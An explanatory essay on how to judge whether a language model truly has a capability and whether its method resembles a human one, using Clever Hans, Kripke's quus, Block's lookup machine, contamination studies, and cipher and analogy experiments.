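# What would show that an AI system has a real capability, and that it works by a non-human route

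## The question, and four ways a system can succeed

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then produces new text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People use them to write software, answer medical questions and prove theorems, but observers disagree about what these successes show. Some credit the system with a capability, meaning a reliable ability to succeed across the cases a task covers, including cases unlike those seen in training. Sceptics often explain the same success as pattern prediction, in which the system continues familiar text or uses surface cues, without a general method. Observers also disagree about the system's route, which is how it gets from a task's input to its answer. A non-human route differs from the route people use for the same task, whether or not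 it is general.

Both disagreements can arise over a simple sum. Suppose someone asks a model for 68 + 57, with no reason to think that sum was in its training data, and it answers 125. Four explanations fit that answer.

- (a) **A stored answer.** The training text contained "68 + 57 = 125" after all, and the model reproduced it.
- (b) **A surface cue that happens to work.** The question was multiple choice and only one option ended in 5. A system that looks at the last digits, 8 and 7, can pick 125 without adding the rest.
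- (c) **A general method unlike the human one.** A computer's processor holds the two numbers as strings of ones and zeros, 1000100 and 111001, and its circuits combine them into 1111101, which is 125. It can do this for any pair of numbers that fits in its memory, and hardly anyone adds that way on paper.
- (d) **A general method like the human one.** Eight and seven make fifteen, write 5 and carry 1; six and five and one make twelve.

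The same ambiguity arises outside arithmetic. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues discuss the story of Maxi, whose chocolate someone moves from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is out. A model that predicts Maxi will look in the blue cupboard may be keeping track of what Maxi believes. But the story and its answer may have been in the model's training data, or the model may be relying on a pattern in the wording.

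The sum 68 + 57 comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. In his example, a person has never added a number as large as 57. All their past sums agree with ordinary addition, but they agree equally well with an invented operation, "quus", which gives x + y when both numbers are below 57 and 5 in every other case. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models and argue that a finite run of correct answers does not establish which rule a model will follow on untested cases. At full strength this proves too much, since Kripke's argument was about people, and nobody concludes that people can't add. Barman and colleagues reply that a community goes on correcting a human speaker, while a model faces only a fixed list of questions. That difference seems to be more about who catches the errors than about what the adder can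 do. But the argument still supports the more modest point that when two rules agree on every case so far, the useful test is one where they give different answers, such as 68 + 57, which is 125 under addition and 5 under quus.

Barman and colleagues also ran an experiment in which models could give the right answer without showing the right steps. They gave several models an explicit rule for addition (add the last digits and the carry, write down the result digit, drop the digits already used, repeat) and asked for the state after every step as well as the sum. On 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, got 90 sums right, but its written steps followed the rule correctly in only 24 of those. Memorized answers probably don't explain the other 66, since there are about eight billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so the model either garbled its record of the steps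 or had some other way to get the sum. It is less clear whether that other way is general. Accuracy fell to 39% at 35 digits, which is some evidence against it, though a person adding 35-digit numbers would make mistakes too. Qwen3-32B is also a small model by the standards of late 2026, so its mistakes are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

### Two questions that people often ask as one

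A system has a real capability if it has a general method. Binary circuits and column addition both qualify, while a stored answer or a surface cue does not. Whether the route is human is a separate question, and of these four only column addition, or something close to it, counts as human. (People add in several ways. Many would turn 68 + 57 into 70 + 55, so "like the human one" covers a family of methods.) The processor therefore has a real capability but uses a non-human route, a combination that an argument can't describe if it asks only one of the two questions.

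Researchers also sometimes leave out the possibility of a general algorithm that no human uses. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of how the model LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct adds, begins from a choice between a human-like step-by-step algorithm and non-algorithmic pattern extraction, neither of which covers such an algorithm. De Leeuw et al. (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, conclude from earlier work that language models do not engage in "human-like reasoning" and rely instead on learned word probabilities. They then test whether models can add despite distracting associations. Failure would be evidence against a general method, but it would not show whether a general method, if a model had one, resembled the human one.

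In public argument, some people show that a model works in a strange way and conclude that it cannot really do the task. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues calls this anthropocentric bias, which means dismissing a capacity because the system does not achieve it in a recognisably human way. Others show that a model does the task and conclude that it thinks as people do. The textbook calls this anthropomorphism, or reading human tendencies into a system too easily. Whether a strange method should ever count against a capability needs a separate argument.

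The four explanations can also apply to the same system. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) finds that a combination of rules of thumb predicts models' behaviour better than the alternatives tested, and adds that rules of thumb and exact computation may coexist in the same model. Similarly, a person may know 7 × 8 by heart but work out 67 × 58 on paper. It is therefore usually more useful to ask in which cases the system has only a stored answer or a cue, and in which it has a method.

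### How a language model learns, and why its training leaves the route open

Developers build a language model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses text that often runs to trillions of tokens, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions to over a trillion numbers that determine its output, so as to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Written out, the procedure looks for parameters Θ that make the sum

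Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ)

as large as possible, where uᵢ is the token at position i and the k tokens before it are the context.

Later stages train the model on tasks. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. Further training moves it towards answers that people prefer. For mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, developers use reinforcement learning. The model produces several attempts, the checker gives each a reward such as +1 or −1, and training makes attempts like those with higher rewards more likely.

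All of this training acts on outputs. If the text reads "68 + 57 =", a stored answer raises the probability of "125" just as well as column addition does, and a checker that looks only at the final number rewards both equally. Training still favours a method to some extent, because no model can store every sum, and a method covers more of them with fewer parameters. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the same kind of network, trained on the same data, learned either a brittle shortcut or a solution that generalised, depending on the training settings. Saying that a model "was only trained to predict the next word" therefore does not decide among the four explanations, because it describes the goal of the first stage of training and not the method the model learned to meet it.

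Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, partly because of a limit in their structure. A model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of operations one after another, however hard the problem. Written steps get round this limit because the model can put a partial result into the text and then read it back, as a person does with a carried digit. In an idealised analysis that Nwadike and colleagues cite, a model that may write t(n) steps on an input of length n can carry out any computation that takes a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, t(n) steps. The 66 correct sums with faulty steps are a reason not to assume that written steps show the model's route to an answer, even though they look like human working.

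### Contamination

A system may be giving a stored answer if its training data contained the test questions or close variants of them. This is called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common causes: a crawler collects the files of a published test along with the rest of the web; blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions repeat the questions; the fine-tuning data include similar questions and answers; or a developer deliberately adds test items to raise the score.

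Models sometimes seem to return stored answers to programming puzzles. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (Adikari and Herath, 2026) tested three inexpensive models on 992 problems from Project Euler, a website where every problem has a single numerical answer. The models were asked to write programs and told not to put known answers straight into the code. They often put in a constant anyway, usually an invented one. Of the 1,843 constants that could be checked against a published answer, 92 (5%) matched. Those matches suggest stored answers, since the program did not compute the number it returned. Correct answers of every kind were concentrated among the early problems, which people discuss widely online. One model, GPT-5.4 mini, got 96 of the first 100 right, 36 of the next 100 and none after that. The later problems are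 also harder, so the drop alone doesn't show whether the model ran out of stored answers or its method stopped working.

A memorised answer can also cause mistakes. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of well-known riddles and measured how closely each model could complete the text. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve a version altered so that the familiar answer was wrong.

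Exact copies of test questions are easier to find in training data than reworded ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for about 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and for every question in MBPP, a set of basic ones. Developers' data-cleaning filters look mainly for matching strings of text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of these reworded duplicates.

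To learn how much this matters, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning over short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the half it had not seen. It did not rise on a related test, but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored near chance there before the training. The model had learned something that carried over to new questions, but perhaps only to questions built the same way, so the gain falls somewhere between a stored answer and a general method. Nwadike and colleagues illustrate the idea with school-style maths problems. A model that has seen three may have to reason its way through the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand can do the next from habit.

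Outsiders can seldom check whether a test's answers were in the training data, because most companies do not publish that data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical work, cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable method for detecting such contamination. It fairly concludes that one can rarely rule contamination out, and that this weakens the inference from a score to a capability. How much depends on the task. A stored answer could easily explain why a system solves a famous riddle, but it is an unlikely explanation for a correct sum of two random five-digit numbers.

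### Clever Hans

Psychologists faced the same kind of problem in 1904, when Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was exhibiting a horse named Hans in Berlin. Hans answered questions about arithmetic, spelling, dates and music by tapping a hoof. It did not look like a trick, because von Osten had taught Hans by a careful classroom method and Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away. In September, a group of thirteen men, including the psychologist Carl Stumpf and a circus manager, watched for signals and found none of a familiar kind. They had asked only whether anyone was cheating, but many people took their report to mean that the horse could think.

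Stumpf then organised a proper investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that October and November. Pfungst (1911) explains in *Clever Hans* what each result would mean under the plan. He would ask Hans questions that nobody present knew the answer to. If Hans still got them right, von Osten was right about him and the inquiry would end. If Hans failed, he must depend on some signal from the people around him, and Pfungst would block Hans's senses one at a time to find it.

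For the first control, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to add them. Neither man knew the other's number. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. After each trial, they repeated the sum once they knew the answer, and Hans got 29 of 31 right. With numbers on cards, he got 8% right when the questioner could not see the card and 98% when the questioner could. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that the horse's fatigue or mood could not explain the difference.

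For the second control, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered 6% of questions correctly when he could not see the questioner and 89% when the questioner stepped into view. Hans wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort does not explain the failures. Pfungst counted 11 doubtful trials, in which Hans might have caught a glimpse, separately. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, more than a third of the trials were doubtful, and Hans got 72% of those right. Counting such trials as "unseen", as von Osten did, would have put the unseen score at about half and made it look as if the horse did not need his eyes.

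After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly, which cued Hans to start tapping. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up a tiny bit, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the head movement on purpose, which got Hans to give any answer Pfungst chose, and by suppressing it, which made Hans fail. Hans is therefore a case of success through surface cues, though his ability to read such small movements was remarkable.

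Pfungst's first control is an example of a marker, an observable result meant to favour one explanation of a success over another. The hundreds of correct answers that Hans gave to crowds were poor markers, because a calculating horse and a horse that watched its questioner would both have produced them. Only the sums that nobody knew could distinguish the two explanations. They also made the claim that Hans could calculate falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false. One writer's rival theory, that Hans obeyed other people only when his master willed it, was hard to falsify because it would excuse almost any failure.

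A falsifiable claim still needs a careful test. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions that a person spoke only inwardly. He tested this with ear-muffs and got almost exactly the results he had predicted. When Pfungst repeated the experiment, Hans answered correctly with his ears covered, and did just as well when Pfungst had not asked the question, even inwardly. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion.

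The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell held up this episode as a model for AI research in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. She wrote up the talk as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Her group had tested models on puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, with the colours given to the models as digits. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, against about 90% for people, and some of their other rules relied on numerical properties of the digits. The digits gave the models an unintended cue, as the questioner's head movements did for the horse, and any training text that already contains the answer does the same. Pfungst could keep the answer from everyone present by having two men whisper, but someone testing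 a language model has to make sure that the answer is absent from trillions of words of training text.

A correct answer under Pfungst's first control would have shown that the answer came from the horse. That is less than Pfungst claimed when he wrote that such an answer "could be the result of a rational process only". Hans might still have memorised a table of small sums, or combined quantities in a way no schoolteacher would recognise. Pfungst would have had to set sums well outside anything von Osten had taught to test for a memorised table. He would have needed different evidence to learn whether Hans added as people do, such as which sums the horse got wrong and by how much.

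## Does an unfamiliar method count against a capability?

Critics who dismiss a success because the system works strangely seldom set out their argument in full. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People do the task by method M.
2. The system does not use M.
3. Nothing can have the capability without using M.
4. Therefore the system lacks the capability.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. If the task is addition and M is the column method that children learn at school, the third premise is false, because a processor that adds in binary does not use M. Other tasks may be different, but anyone who uses the argument needs to give a reason to think that only M can accomplish the task.

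Reasons for thinking a task requires a particular mechanism can be plausible and still be wrong. Some researchers had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks need feedback, in which later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, concluded from a case study that feedback might not be necessary. Even if people rely on feedback, that would show only that it is one way to do the task.

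The premise about people is often uncertain too. Psychologists still disagree about how people work out what someone else believes. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, some think people apply a folk theory of the mind, some think people imagine themselves in the other person's place, and some think they do both. As long as M is in dispute, it is hard to establish that a language model does not use it.

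### Mechanistic chauvinism

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for treating any substantive difference from human strategy as evidence that a model's solution lacks generality, even when the model does as well as the average person or better. They count this as one of two neglected kinds of anthropocentric bias. The other is assuming that a failed test always shows a missing capability.

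They too distinguish stored answers from general methods, using addition as their example. A table of memorised sums is no help with a sum it doesn't contain, while a general algorithm could make a model competent even if no person adds that way. The distinction doesn't depend on whether the method resembles a human one, and memorising sums is if anything the more human method, since schoolchildren do it.

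An unfamiliar method is not evidence that a capability is missing, but it does remove one reason for inferring the capability from a short test. An examiner who watches a child get twenty sums right will usually conclude that the child can add, because the examiner knows how children who get twenty sums right tend to go about it and what else they can do. Millière and Rathkopf point out that psychological tests rely on background assumptions about how humans operate, and that there is no reason to presume those assumptions hold for language models. A system that uses an unfamiliar method therefore needs a longer and more varied test than a child does.

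They also argue that human abilities can tell researchers what to look for without setting the conditions for finding it. This responds to the objection that human cognition may be the only proper yardstick, since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learn from human text. If an ability is defined partly by its physical basis, such as neurons, then a silicon computer lacks it by definition, and no experiment could bear on the matter. This seems right, but it needs extending to cover a critic who leaves neurons out and defines adding as column addition, which also settles the question by definition. The better reply to that critic is that the definition excludes things everyone already relies on to add.

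### Competence and performance

Following Noam Chomsky, linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, usually defined as the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, the observable behaviour. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or have the competence but perform badly because of panic. Because "knowledge" might imply something only humans have, Millière and Rathkopf define both terms without it. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions, without specifying a method in either definition.

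Psychologists who study people apply the distinction in both directions. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models use it almost entirely to discount good scores. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes a similar habit in theoretical linguistics, where scholars have used the distinction to dismiss language models as mere records of usage, and argues that this dismissal may be premature.

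Discounting bad scores can be just as justified. In a study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the task. When Andrew Lampinen later put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

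An appeal to "ideal conditions" could excuse any failure, so it needs a limit. Millière and Rathkopf require that the cause of the failure lie in parts of the system that do not contribute to its successes. That can be hard to establish without looking inside the model. Lampinen used a simpler check, removing the supposed obstacle and seeing whether the model could then do the task.

### What "the same method" means

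Marr (1982), a neuroscientist, distinguished three levels at which one can explain a device that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as an example. The top level is what the register computes and why. It computes addition, which is defined by the conditions a bill should meet: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, paying for them in two piles doesn't change it either, and a refund cancels a purchase. The middle level is how the register computes this, including how it represents numbers (as decimal digits, say) and its algorithm (start from the right and carry). The bottom level is the physical machinery.

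A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the cash register on entirely different hardware. Marr also mentions a machine built from a wooden construction toy that played noughts and crosses using the standard algorithm that never loses. Two systems can therefore match at one level and differ at the next. Running on silicon makes a language model's hardware different from a person's, but it doesn't show whether the model works by a human route.

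The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wanted a theory of the mind to do more than give the same answers as people. His example in *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998) is computer arithmetic. A program that gets sums right in binary does not explain how people get them right, but he does not conclude that computers can't do arithmetic.

Pylyshyn called the two kinds of match weak and strong equivalence. According to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026), two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also follow the same algorithm and build it from the same basic operations.

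Whether two systems use "the same algorithm" depends on how finely one describes it. A simple binary adder and a child both work through the columns from the right and carry. A finer description separates even two children, if one remembers that 8 + 7 is 15 and the other counts up on her fingers. The premise that a system "does not use M" therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the level of detail. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) accepts a version of this point in a dispute over whether language models can reveal anything about how people process language. It agrees with its critics that researchers must be explicit about which level they want to explain and what evidence would bear on it.

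Richardson and colleagues consider Pylyshyn's standard too demanding for comparing brains with computers. They propose a looser one, based on seven features of how a solver works, including trial and revision, tolerance of uncertainty and responsiveness to the material. A honeybee swarm choosing a nest site has some of these features without using any human algorithm. In their view, intelligence is this kind of activity, not what the activity produces. That may be a good account of intelligence, but not every capability requires these features, because a pocket calculator can add with almost none of them.

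### A test that requires human reasoning

Some psychologists want to require that an AI system use human methods. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2023), in *What Should Replace the Turing Test?*, note that chatbots now pass Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. They propose asking instead whether a program reasons as humans do.

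Their examiners would first give the program problems on which people depart from standard logic, and would fail it if its answers differed from people's. For example, people who are told that it is cold or cloudy infer that it is possibly cold. Standard logics of possibility don't allow this inference, because if it is cloudy, the statement is true even if cold is impossible. People also reject some inferences that logic allows. If they are told that it is possibly hot, they won't conclude that it is possibly hot or humid or both, because nothing they were told suggests that it might be humid.

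A program that matches people would next have to explain its refusals, ideally by pointing out that the premise doesn't support the added possibility. The examiners would then check its source code for the main components of programs known to simulate human reasoning, such as a fast intuitive system and a slower one that can withdraw a conclusion. A program with very different principles would fail. If the program relies on deep learning, the family of techniques behind language models, the result would be inconclusive until another algorithm could explain how it reasons.

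This is a sensible approach to Johnson-Laird and Ragni's question, because matching people's answers would not by itself show that a system reached them the same way. Their examples also suggest that for some tasks human judgement is part of what counts as success. For example, an assistant that was told it was raining and concluded that it was raining or there was a rhinoceros in the bath would be logically correct but tiresome in conversation.

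But failing Johnson-Laird and Ragni's test does not show that a program cannot reason. A program that followed standard logic perfectly would fail at the first stage, yet it might be excellent at proving theorems. They come close to equating reasoning with human reasoning when they write that chatbots "do not think", since their main argument is that such programs do not reason as humans do.

The test also needs an agreed theory of human reasoning, which they acknowledge is controversial. The theory behind their examples is Johnson-Laird's own. Asking the program to explain itself has a further weakness, because people are unreliable at explaining their own reasoning. Van Duijn and colleagues cite classic experiments in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably were not the causes. A program's explanation may be no better a guide to how it reached its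 answer than its written steps are.

### A machine that stores every conversation

Millière and Rathkopf's table of sums is an easy case because it has gaps. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined one without gaps. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and keeps those in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with the three lines typed so far, and so on until the hour is up.

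The machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed. Block argues that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man seems to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters choose all the moves.

If Block is right, a method can count against a capability even when the behaviour is flawless. He denies that this is chauvinism. He imagines humans meeting Martians, trading with them and enjoying their films, then discovering that Martian minds process information quite differently. To conclude that the Martians were not intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". His more specific objection to the machine is that it only echoes other people's intelligence and lacks the richness of processing that intelligence requires.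 Block admits that he can't say much about what this richness is, but he needs only one clear case that lacks it.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. Neither position helps the chauvinist, because neither counts the machine as unintelligent just for being unlike a person.

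The machine is still a problem for anyone who wants to identify a capability by its successes. The usual check is to try cases unlike those the system has seen, but no such cases exist within the hour the machine covers. Such a machine is impractical by Block's own figures. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and a conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He sets this aside because he is arguing about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be conceivable.

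The size of the table matters when someone tests a real system. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, far too many for any model to store, so a model that reliably adds random pairs cannot be looking up whole sums. It may be looking up parts of them, as people do when they recall the sums of single digits and combine them by carrying. Relying on stored pieces does not count against a capability if a general procedure combines them.

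Conversation is a weaker test than random sums in this respect. Block points out that real people misread things, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them might manage with a fairly small table and some tricks. He is thinking of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and returning stock questions. It had about two hundred lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

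### When the human route is part of the claim

An unfamiliar method doesn't matter to someone buying a calculator, but it would refute a program offered as a theory of how people see or speak. In 1976, Marr and Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm for stereo vision, which matches the images from the two eyes to recover depth. Experiments on human perception later convinced them that the brain does not use this algorithm, and that their second one, from 1979, was roughly right. Both algorithms were based on the same computational theory. The experiments counted against the 1976 algorithm as an account of the brain, but they did not show that it failed to match images.

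Centaur, a language model from Binz and colleagues, raises the same issue. Its developers fine-tuned it on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted human behaviour on tasks outside its training better than models designed for those tasks. Richardson and colleagues regard it as at most weakly equivalent to human cognition. They cite evidence that Centaur often still fits people's choices when researchers remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that, unlike people, it does not use what the instructions mean. This counts against Centaur as a model of how people decide. It also limits its use for forecasting, since it would presumably go wrong on a familiar-looking task with new instructions.

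The dispute in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* concerns human language. One critic, Resnik, proposes a thought experiment about aliens who learn to produce language by reading all the text ever written, and whose brains humans can examine. The aliens would be able to write in either case, but Resnik doubts that similar behaviour would imply similar mechanisms, while the reply expresses more confidence that the mechanisms would converge.

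Some uses call for both kinds of claim. A program that marks arithmetic homework needs only the right answers, but to tell a pupil where the working went wrong, it also needs a fairly accurate account of how pupils add, though it can add by a different method itself.

### Route as a guide to failure

Knowing how a system works helps predict which of its answers will be wrong, so the method matters even to someone who wants only correct answers. A person adding 68 and 57 on paper may forget to carry and get 115. A processor that stores each number in eight binary digits will not make that mistake, but it can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. Unless its program checks for overflow, it will give 200 + 100 as 44, because it drops 256 from any sum above 255.

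Marr thought that different algorithms tend to fail in "radically different ways" when they are pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. Pylyshyn gives the example of a calculator whose last digit is sometimes off by one from the answer worked out by hand. The difference comes from how the calculator represents numbers and how much room it has to store them. Teachers know which mistakes to expect from pupils, but an unfamiliar method may produce errors where nobody thinks to check.

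Van Duijn and colleagues describe a larger example, from work by Vafa and others. Models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan could predict the next turn almost perfectly, but their performance collapsed when the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours. A street map reconstructed from the models' predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. In a later study, models trained on planetary orbits predicted the paths accurately, but the force laws implicit in their predictions, unlike Newton's law, did not carry over to new physics problems.

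The taxi models could have handled the detours with a coherent map, even one in a format no person would use, so their failure was not due to using a non-human method. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that the training data were too narrow, since sensible taxi journeys cover only a small part of what a street network allows. In the same research, a model trained on randomly generated games of the board game Othello passed coherence tests that a model trained on championship games failed. To check whether a navigation system has learned a coherent map or only common journeys, someone could therefore close a few streets and test it on the detours.

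## Evidence from errors and from altered tasks

If different methods fail in different ways, a system's failures can help reveal which method it uses. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, recommend this approach for comparing people, animals and machines. Since a success usually fits several methods, they want researchers to focus less on whether a subject solves a problem and more on finding a signature, a pattern of errors, biases or limits that one method would produce and another would not. For example, answering 115 to 68 + 57 suggests column addition with a forgotten carry, while the correct answer, 125, fits almost any method.

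The approach comes from research on animals. Some New Caledonian crows that have pushed a small platform with their beaks to release food will later drop stones onto it through a tube, without trial and error. They may understand that the platform needs force, or they may have learned only that something has to touch it. A crow that has learned only about contact should ignore an object's weight. To see whether crows make this error, Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (*How Insightful Is 'Insight'?*, 2016) offered twelve crows a choice of 15-gram blocks, which worked, and 1-gram blocks of another colour, which did not. Only two crows dropped any blocks. One dropped 22 light blocks and 12 heavy ones, and the other dropped a single light block and gave up.

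The researchers also tested whether the crows could tell the blocks apart. They taught the crows that had not solved the task to drop stones, and these crows then picked a heavy block first in 125 of 140 trials. So crows can notice weight once they have learned that it matters. Two birds are a small sample, but the design is a good model for tests of AI. The researchers identified two methods that could each explain the success, found an error that only one of them would produce, and then ruled out another cause of that error.

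### A cipher that should not depend on the message

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, looked for signs of pattern prediction. They reasoned that a model trained to predict the next word should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They tested five models on eleven tasks, including decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl", and counting back 13 places from each letter recovers the original word.

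GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Someone who counts back letter by letter should not show this gap, because F stands for S whatever the rest of the message says. They would make mistakes, but about as many in an ordinary sentence as in an odd one of the same length. (In practice, people might also guess the end of a familiar phrase and so show a small gap.)

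The preprint *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that when models made large errors, they often produced a recognisable saying or quotation. Sometimes GPT-4's "decoded" message was about ciphers, apparently because the instructions had mentioned them. A person who miscounts when decoding a cipher gets misspelled words rather than a fluent sentence about something else.

A small calculation shows how such errors could arise. Suppose a system scores each possible message by multiplying two numbers:

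score = (how well the message fits the coded letters) × (how common it is as English)

Someone who applies the rule perfectly gives the true message a fit of 1 and every other message a fit of 0, so how common the messages are makes no difference. A system that has learned the cipher only roughly might give the true message a fit of 0.6 and a similar sentence a fit of 0.1. If the similar sentence is ten times as common, its score is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is higher than the true message's score of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the system gives the wrong answer.

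A system that only guessed common sentences would almost never recover an uncommon one, so GPT-4 must have used the letters to some extent to score 13%. It probably combined applying the rule with guessing. McCoy and colleagues claim only that unlikely answers are harder for language models, and state that they are not claiming models are incapable of these tasks.

These results are dated, since GPT-4 is a model from 2023, and the test simply asked it for the answer. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that prompting strong models of the time to write out the decoding one letter at a time helped a great deal but still left them far from perfect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) then gave the test to o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It decoded 92% of the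 most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. The gap was no smaller in percentage points, but o1-preview decoded likely sentences only about twice as often as unlikely ones, compared with about four times as often for GPT-4.

On some other tasks, o1-preview made almost no errors on the unusual version but used more reasoning. It formed acronyms almost as accurately from the second letters of words (99.9% correct) as from the first letters (100%), but it used far more tokens of hidden reasoning for the second letters. This is weaker evidence about its route than the cipher errors are, since a person would probably be slower with second letters too.

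*Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way to generate better instructions for models. These instructions helped most with the less common cipher shifts, perhaps because they explained what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. The reasoning models in that work, such as o3-mini, are well behind the best models of late 2026. The cipher experiments are good evidence about how particular models worked between 2023 and 2025, but much weaker evidence about current models, which can write a short program to do the decoding.

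### Invented alphabets

Researchers can also alter a task so that its rule still applies but the familiar answer no longer helps. In 2023, the psychologist Taylor Webb and two colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at several kinds of analogy. One kind used strings of letters. For example, if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? The usual answer is pqrt. But the alphabet appears in its normal order all over the internet, so GPT-3 might have been continuing familiar sequences.

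Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) by setting the puzzles in invented alphabets, some with up to 20 letters out of their usual order and others with symbols in place of letters. For example, if an alphabet begins m, q, a, t, z, then changing mqa to mqt is equivalent to changing abc to abd. People solved these puzzles about as well as the originals, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell also asked the models which letter followed a given one in the new alphabet. The models usually answered correctly, so they had not simply misunderstood the instructions.

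Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models' real difficulty was counting. They used a scrambled alphabet in which some puzzles required steps of two letters. GPT-4 did badly on its own, but reached roughly human level when it could write and run code to count positions. Lampinen made the same kind of check with nested sentences. The GPT-4 result suggests that the model could find the analogy but could not reliably carry it out. Whether it had the capability depends on which of these two abilities the task was meant to measure. People needed no code, so their route was probably different in either case.

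Newer models can do much better. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave each of five newer models 1,200 problems in a scrambled alphabet. The problems covered six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence, sorting it or correcting a wrong letter.

| Model | Correct, steps of one letter | Correct, steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
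| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

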